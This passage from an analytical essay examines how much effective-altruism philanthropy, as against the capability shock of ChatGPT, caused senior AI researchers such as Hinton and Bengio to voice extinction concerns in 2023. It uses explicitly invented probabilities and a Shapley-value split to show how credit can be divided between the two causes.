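Cho came from the same circle of mentors and students as Bengio, used the same methods and also knew what attention had made possible. But he hadn't spent two years working on reasoning, as Bengio had, which is one plausible reason ChatGPT affected them differently. His remark to Brownell that academics are always craving funding suggests another, that he was already somewhat suspicious of the organisations behind the warnings.

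Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, who shared the 2017 Mila grant, show the effect of the money without Bengio's other influences. Within a few months both had taken second jobs, Pineau as head of Facebook's new research laboratory in Montreal and Precup as head of DeepMind's.

Pineau became one of the clearer public critics of the extinction talk. In June 2023, by then Meta's vice president for AI research, she told MIT Technology Review that a rational discussion of risk multiplies the probability of an outcome by its cost. People who worry about extinction, she said, set the cost at infinity, which makes every other risk negligible by comparison. She is right that an infinite cost has this effect, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then outweigh any certain harm. But her argument doesn't apply to someone who assigns extinction a finite cost and a probability of 5%, the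 median survey answer.

Precup doesn't seem to have taken a prominent public position on extinction either way, though she doesn't appear to doubt that powerful AI is possible. *Reward Is Enough*, which she co-wrote in 2021 with Sutton and two DeepMind colleagues, argues that an agent trained only to maximise reward could develop general intelligence. Russell would read that as a description of the danger. A safety grant and a belief that reinforcement learning might produce general intelligence were evidently not enough to make her a campaigner, though her private opinion is unknown.

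Three people received the 2017 money as lead researchers, and one of them became an advocate six years later. That is a poor result if the purpose was to create alarmed professors. But Open Philanthropy's stated purpose was to fund research and reach students, and by that standard the later views of Pineau and Precup matter little.

### Employer and temperament

Most of the dissenters had held jobs at companies, while Bengio's main post was at a university and Hinton spoke out only as he left Google. This pattern may reflect employers' influence, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, so working in industry doesn't rule out concern. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are relaxed about AI are more willing to work for the firms that build it. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of 2023 respondents with public data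 about them, including whether they worked in industry or academia, and found that most of these factors had no significant association with the outcome respondents expected. Across the field as a whole, where researchers work probably explains little about what they believe, though it may explain more about who feels free to speak, as it did with Hinton.

Temperament is harder to assess. Cho dislikes heroes and LeCun enjoys an argument, and either trait could make a person more resistant to a famous colleague's warning. But nobody measured these traits before 2022, and it is too easy to find a fitting trait once the outcome is known.

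### Douglas Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind without any known EA grant. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist about absurd questions he and a colleague had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. When they asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter concluded that the system had no idea what it was talking about.

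A year after writing his article, Hofstadter told an interviewer that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that networks of this kind would not produce anything like human thought for a very long time, and he now feared that people would soon be to machines what cockroaches are to people. David Brooks brought the interview to a wide audience in a New York Times column that July. Hofstadter had written the article while AI Impacts was fielding its 2022 survey, so his views and the field's shifted over the same fourteen months.

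New capabilities alone do not seem to explain Douglas Hofstadter's alarm in 2023, because he had known the arguments about AI risk for decades. In 2000 he organised a symposium at Stanford on whether robots would replace humanity by 2100, with speakers such as Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He was also afraid earlier than his 2023 account suggests. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, describes him telling a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified by their work. At the time, he mainly feared that machines would produce music and humour by shallow tricks, and so cheapen the human mind.

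Hofstadter, much like Russell, had exposure without philanthropy. His case shows that a grant or an EA contact isn't necessary for concern, but it can't show that the shock of new capabilities is sufficient. He had already thought about the question for twenty years before he tried the chatbots. His case is also known mainly because he changed his mind, and no one would have written a column about an equally well-read cognitive scientist who tried GPT-4 and wasn't worried.

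Like Bengio, he had published theories about what such networks could not do, and GPT-4 did some of those things. But LeCun's and Sutton's theories concern learning from the physical world and from experience, and a chatbot's fluency doesn't contradict them. How shocked a researcher was seems to have depended on what they had previously argued such networks could not do.

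## Claims of credit, and how credit can be divided between two causes

In the last week of November 2023, a defender of effective altruism and a journalist investigating it both linked the alarm about AI to the movement's work. The movement was under scrutiny because OpenAI's board had just fired Sam Altman, who got his job back four days later, and two of the directors involved had ties to effective altruism. The defender counted the alarm as an achievement, while the journalist treated it as a reason for suspicion. Neither tried to work out what Hinton and Bengio would have thought without the movement.

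### Scott Alexander's list

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had welcomed *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously, was tired of hearing that effective altruists had only ever endorsed Sam Bankman-Fried and bungled the OpenAI affair. *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (Alexander, 2023) credits the movement with accomplishments ranging from 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria, to a few hundred donated kidneys. On AI, he wrote that the movement had founded the field of AI safety and "incubated it from nothing" to the point where Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Bill Gates and hundreds of others had endorsed it and urged policymakers to take it seriously.

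Alexander counted something as an accomplishment "if EA either provided the funding or did the work". This rule is a fair way to answer people who say the movement did nothing, but it doesn't measure counterfactual impact, because applying it doesn't require considering what would have happened without that funding or work.

For example, Open Philanthropy could count the safety research from its 2017 Mila grant because it funded the work, and Mila could count the same research because its people did the work. Both claims satisfy the rule. If every contributor claims all of a joint result, the claims add up to more than the result, and none of them shows whether the research would have happened without that contributor.

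The entry on AI also claims both that the movement founded the field and that this work brought Hinton and Bengio to endorse it. These claims need different evidence. The first depends on what Alexander admitted was "slightly conflating" effective altruism with AI doomerism and with rationalism, the online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 and Bostrom founded his in 2005, but according to Campos and Schiff, a group of Oxford academics coined the term "effective altruism" only in 2011. As for the second claim, Hinton and Bengio endorsed the field after the movement had spent years building it, but also within months of ChatGPT's release.

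Alexander was more careful in claiming credit for chickens. The footnotes to *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* explain that campaigners had won cage-free commitments covering about 800 million hens, and that he claimed only 400 million because some of the organisations involved weren't part of the movement. He also halved his deworming estimate to allow for overheads and checked his malaria figure against the worldwide fall in deaths. He applied no such discount to the professors. It is hard to define half of Hinton's endorsement, but the probability that he would give it can be divided between causes.

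The claim is also stronger for some names on the list, which includes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, than for others. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. So Hassabis already knew people who worried about AI when his company was starting, more than ten years before he signed the extinction statement. This is evidence that he was exposed to their concerns and had help finding money, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom.

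### The replies on the EA Forum

Effective altruists discussed the post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Geoffrey Miller praised it as an excellent introduction for people made sceptical by the recent scandals, and recommended its "fact-based" style to others. The forecaster Eli Lifland agreed that the movement had done some really good things but didn't think Alexander had shown that it was good for the world overall.

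Lifland complained that Alexander had made little attempt to compare the AI entries with one another or to show that they had done more good than harm. Many of the movement's leaders think AI is the most important problem, and by their reckoning the 200,000 lives are a small part of the total. Out of about eight billion people, 200,000 is 0.0025%, so saving them is worth about as much as lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, before counting any future generations. The AI entries could easily have done more good or more harm than that. Lifland pointed out that people who work on AI safety disagree about several of them, including the founding of Anthropic. He later added that Alexander had admitted a mistake, which answered part of his criticism.

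Ben West replied that Alexander was arguing from his critics' premises, and that language about tiny changes in extinction risk would have put those readers off. Lifland mostly agreed, but he thought the title led readers to expect a defence of the movement on its own terms.

Lifland, West and Miller didn't discuss whether Hinton and Bengio would have become alarmed without the movement. Lifland's calculation shows why this matters to effective altruists in particular: if the movement won over the field's most famous researchers, that might be worth more than all its malaria nets. A mistake about who caused their alarm could therefore be the biggest mistake on the list.

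### The same claim as an accusation

Two days before the forum post, Brownell had described a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" to convince lawmakers and the public that AI threatens humanity's existence. She pointed out that both letter organisers had shared a donor, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate, and that it had made at least six AI grants to researchers in Canada. She also found that most of the organisations behind Britain's AI Safety Summit had links to effective altruism.

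Her article also reported a broader charge from the philosopher Émile Torres, who with the former Google AI researcher Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL for a bundle of philosophies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres told Brownell that their adherents see technology as leading to heaven or hell, with superintelligent AI bringing either utopia or annihilation. On this account, fear of extinction comes from the same source as the hope of merging with machines.

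Richard Sutton, who had refused to sign the pause letter, thought the letters were a deliberate attempt to shift which opinions people consider respectable. He had read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark and said he couldn't find an argument in them, only people "using all the levers to generate fear". Sutton had as much exposure to these ideas as anyone and was not persuaded, which is useful evidence against the strongest form of the charge.

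Supporters and critics of effective altruism mostly agree about what the movement did. Alexander's list of its achievements includes becoming so influential that Politico accused effective altruists of taking over Washington. He also wrote that they had "won the PR war", citing the 70% of American voters who wanted extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. If the movement didn't cause Hinton's and Bengio's concern, both the boast and the accusation are wrong about the two men, whether or not their concern was justified.

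Brownell has good evidence on money and coordination. Nonprofits organised the letters, staff at one recruited signatories for the other's letter, and donors paid for people to work on policy. But a campaign can spread concern it didn't create. When Tegmark invited people to join "Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", he was relying on concern that the three had already expressed.

Brownell also profiled Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada. He started reading about AI risk in 2015, when he still thought climate change was the defining problem of his time, and one of the books was a collection that Bostrom had co-edited. In 2022 a fund linked to effective altruism gave him two grants totalling $104,000, which he said helped get the organisation off the ground. The grants came seven years after he started reading, so they can't have changed his mind. They paid for his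 time, and Bostrom's donors may have contributed to the books. The money helped him work as an advocate but hardly produced a mass movement. About 20 people came when he spoke at a rally on Parliament Hill in October 2023.

*AI Risks* (2023), an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, makes the narrower charge that a technology elite, some of them moved by effective altruism, "boosted" the warnings. That word fits the record better than "manufactured", because boosting a warning means spreading it further. The essay suggests a different motive for Hinton and Bengio, who spent decades arguing with doubters and now seem invested in the idea that their creations have no limits. Pride may have played some part. But Hinton had believed for most of his career that brains were better than computer models, and Bengio had published arguments about what his own field's networks lacked, so neither man habitually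 overrated these systems.

Bengio told Brownell by email that he was not affiliated with either letter organiser and did not identify as an effective altruist. She had also asked what effect TESCREAL thinking had had on his views, but his statement didn't directly address that question. He had already partly answered it in his August essay, where he credited Russell's book. Brownell noted that Russell's centre received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. This links Bengio to the donors through the book, but only weakly, because Russell had published the warning before the centre or its funding existed. Hinton and Open Philanthropy didn't respond to Brownell.

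### How much credit Open Philanthropy claims

Four months later, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the annual review *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) that the organization's funding had played a "(sometimes modest) role" in some of the year's most important developments. He said its early commitment to AI safety had contributed to greater awareness of the risks, and pointed to the extinction statement, which one of its grantees had published.

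Berger also said what he thought would have happened without Open Philanthropy's work to develop the field, though Alexander's rule did not require this. He thought fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help and "policymakers would have been slower to act". He didn't say that Hinton or Bengio would have remained unconcerned.

He added that Open Philanthropy had been surprised by the level of public interest in AI, but not by the underlying progress. If that is true, it wasn't following a plan to produce the alarm of 2023. However, critics were accusing it of undue influence when he wrote this, which gave him a reason to sound modest.

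A year later, Berger had a reason to boast because Open Philanthropy had begun looking for other donors to work with. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) quoted a 2016 forecast by his co-founder Holden Karnofsky, which gave at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. He claimed credit for foresight, calling this view and the grants that followed from it "very prescient in hindsight". Predicting advances in AI doesn't cause them, but funding people to prepare for them can help those people.

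Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) is a direct appeal to donors, so it should contain the organisation's best examples of success. It credits grants with tests for dangerous capabilities, data on AI progress, early research on controlling untrustworthy systems, and courses that trained more than 4,500 people. It mentions Bengio's praise for one grantee, the research group Epoch AI, but does not list persuading senior academics as a success. It also says that AI progress itself "has significantly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety". The omission of senior academics may mean little, because these are only examples and a donor might think it tactless to claim credit for changing a Turing Award winner's mind. Still, a fundraising appeal that credits the technology with attracting researchers is good evidence for the capability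 shock.

In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the EA Forum, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, gave his own opinion that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. He added that writings about AI risk had influenced many of those people long before. He thought public argument could have only a limited effect while the evidence remained unclear. That would explain why the arguments had moved so few senior researchers by 2022.

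These accounts are close to Open Philanthropy's 2017 review, in which it judged its marginal effect on the 2015 grant round to be small. The organisation claims much less credit than either Alexander or its critics give it.

### Why the shares add up to more than the whole

An example with invented numbers shows why people can disagree about credit even when they agree about everything that happened. A senior researcher has a 2% chance of being alarmed about AI by the end of 2023 if he never meets the arguments and no striking new system appears. The chance is 5% with exposure to the arguments alone, 30% with the capability shock alone, and 70% with both.

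Both causes were present in 2023, and together they raised the chance from 2% to 70%, a rise of 68 points. Without exposure, the chance would have been 30%, so exposure made a difference of 40 points. Without the shock, it would have been 5%, so the shock made a difference of 65 points. Both are correct counterfactual impacts, but they add up to 105 points, more than the total rise of 68.

The two claims of credit overlap because some of the alarm needed both causes. Exposure alone adds 3 points and the shock alone adds 28, while the other 37 of the 68 points appear only when the two combine, the same effect as in Bengio's "one plus one" remark. Removing either cause removes all 37 points, so each cause's impact includes them. A donor can accurately report 40 points of impact, and someone else can accurately credit the chatbots with 65, but the two figures can't be added because both include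 the same 37 points.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up to the whole. Each cause's share is the amount it adds when the causes are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order, of which there are only two when there are two causes.

| Order of arrival | Points exposure adds | Points the shock adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure first, then the shock | 3 | 65 |
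| The shock first, then exposure | 40 | 28 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 21.5 | 46.5 |

The shares are 21.5 and 46.5, which add up to 68. Each cause is credited with what it would have achieved alone, plus half of the 37 joint points.

The equal split is a convention. It is fair in that it treats the causes alike, but nothing about the researcher's mind makes half of the joint points belong to the chatbot. A reply to Muehlhauser shows how such a number can come from convenience. The commenter was discussing how much of a project's funding Open Philanthropy had really influenced, and gave Open Philanthropy 50% of the credit. He said he chose that figure mostly because it was an obvious one to settle on, and that a lower number might be more reasonable because many other people had been involved.

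A historian who wants shares of credit that add up can use the Shapley division. For a donor who wants to know what difference the exposure made, the right figure is 40 points. But that donor had to decide years earlier, without knowing that a shock was coming. If the chance of a shock by 2023 had looked like 25% in 2017, the expected gain from exposure would have been about 12 points, from a 25% chance of 40 points and a 75% chance of 3. The same spending could therefore look mediocre in 2017 and excellent in 2023, and Berger's word "prescient" partly refers to that gap.

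The result depends most on the chance that the chatbots alone would alarm a researcher who had never met the arguments, and nobody has measured that chance. If it were 60% instead of 30%, exposure's impact would fall from 40 points to 10, and its Shapley share from 21.5 to 6.5. Hofstadter's case doesn't help, because he had known the arguments for decades. Most senior researchers had at least heard of them by 2022, so there are few people from whom to estimate it.

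### Exposure that would have come anyway

The 40 points are the effect of exposure, and donors were only one source of exposure. Suppose there was an even chance that the researcher would have met the arguments without any funders, through a student, a novel or a newspaper. Without philanthropy, his probability would then have been 50%, the average of 70% with exposure and 30% without it. Philanthropy's impact is therefore 70 minus 50, or 20 points, which is half the effect of exposure. Its Shapley share also halves, to 10.75 points.

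The result varies a lot between researchers. Someone with a 90% chance of encountering the arguments anyway would have a 66% chance of becoming alarmed without funders, and philanthropy would add only 4 points. If the chance of encountering the arguments anyway were 10%, philanthropy would add 36 points. Bengio is probably nearer the first case, since Krueger was already worried when he joined Bengio's laboratory and Russell began warning people before Open Philanthropy funded him. The second case fits a young researcher in a department where nobody talked about the subject until a donor paid for a workshop.

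Campos and Schiff note that a grant's counterfactual also includes where the money would otherwise have gone. If a foundation hadn't funded Alice, it might have funded Bob. Similarly, if Open Philanthropy hadn't supported one workshop, a researcher who attended it might have gained the same exposure at another. The impact of a single grant can therefore be close to zero even when philanthropy as a whole matters a good deal.

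The calculation so far covers only concern, but donors also paid for organisations that helped people speak publicly. Suppose 60% of alarmed researchers would state their fears publicly on their own, and 90% would if a nonprofit organised a statement. With both funded exposure and a funded statement, the researcher has a 70% chance of being concerned and so a 63% chance of speaking (90% of 70%). Without either, the chance of concern is 50% and the chance of speaking is 30% (60% of 50%). Philanthropy then raises the chance of speaking by 33 percentage points, more than the 20 points it added to concern. The organised statement would add almost nothing for Hinton, who could call a newspaper.

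### If the movement also helped to build the chatbots

Alexander's own list suggests that the shock, which the example has so far treated as external, came partly from within the movement. He credits effective altruists with developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to give answers that people prefer, and calls it the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. In his footnotes, he says that OpenAI's safety team wrote the original paper and that at least two of its six authors were self-identified effective altruists, including Paul Christiano, its lead author. The people who judged the first answers were volunteers whom Christiano had found in the movement and among the rationalists.

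In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj counts the same work against the movement. He adds that a small group of effective altruists worked out scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance, early on. He argues that these laws gave companies the confidence to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, though he admits that all this might have happened anyway. He also calls Dario Amodei an early effective altruist, while Alexander wrote that he couldn't tell whether Amodei was one, so it is uncertain who belonged to the movement.

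This changes the calculation. Suppose that without the movement there would have been only an even chance of exposure and, independently, an even chance of a capability shock by the end of 2023. The four cases, in which the chance of alarm is 2%, 5%, 30% and 70%, would then be equally likely, and the average chance would be about 27%. Removing the whole movement would therefore lower the chance of alarm from 70% by about 43 points, more than twice the 20-point drop from removing funded exposure.

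This larger number doesn't measure how much good the movement did. Part of it comes from helping to build the systems that frightened researchers, which a person who fears AI should count as a harm. The credit also belongs more to the movement's members than to its donors, since companies employed the people who did most of this work. The even chance of a shock is probably too generous to the movement as well. Google already had its own chatbots, according to Hinton, and PaLM explained his joke without OpenAI's help.

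### Counting in months

Counting only the concern voiced by the end of 2023 makes each cause look as though it either worked or failed. Without the movement, many researchers would still have met the arguments a little later, because newspapers covered them widely after ChatGPT. Philanthropy brought these researchers' alarm forward, so it makes more sense to measure its effect by how much sooner they became concerned.

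Suppose the 40-point gap due to exposure peaked at the end of 2023, after growing steadily from almost nothing over the 13 months following ChatGPT's release, and then closed steadily over the next 24 months as everyone else caught up. The gap then averages 20 points over 37 months, so exposure gave each researcher an average of 7.4 extra months of alarm (20% of 37). If there was always an even chance that a researcher would have met the arguments without funders, philanthropy contributed half of that, or 3.7 months.

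The shock's effect also looks smaller when measured in time. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, another company might have released something as impressive a year later. The 65 points that the shock adds would then have arrived 12 months late, and 65% of 12 months is 7.8 months. At the deadline, the shock adds 65 points and exposure adds 40, but measured in time they are nearly equal, at 7.8 months and 7.4 months. These results depend mostly on the assumed delays. If the next company had needed three years, the shock would be worth 23.4 months.

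The effect of a delay depends on which months it covers. Bengio signed the pause letter on 29 March 2023. If his first warning had come 7.4 months later, around 10 November, it would have followed the July Senate hearing where he testified and come just after Britain's AI Safety Summit. Canada's innovation minister told that summit that Bengio had been appointed to chair an international study of the risks and promise of the most advanced AI. With that delay, another expert, perhaps a less worried one, might have been chairing it.

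Berger later reported that politicians were less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, citing as an example the California governor's veto of a bill that would have required developers to assess risks. Fewer people might therefore have been willing to act on a warning given in 2024. But Hinton and Bengio had helped to create the interest of 2023. If they had both spoken a year later, some of that interest might also have come a year later, and the delay would have done less harm than the drop in interest between 2023 and 2024 suggests.
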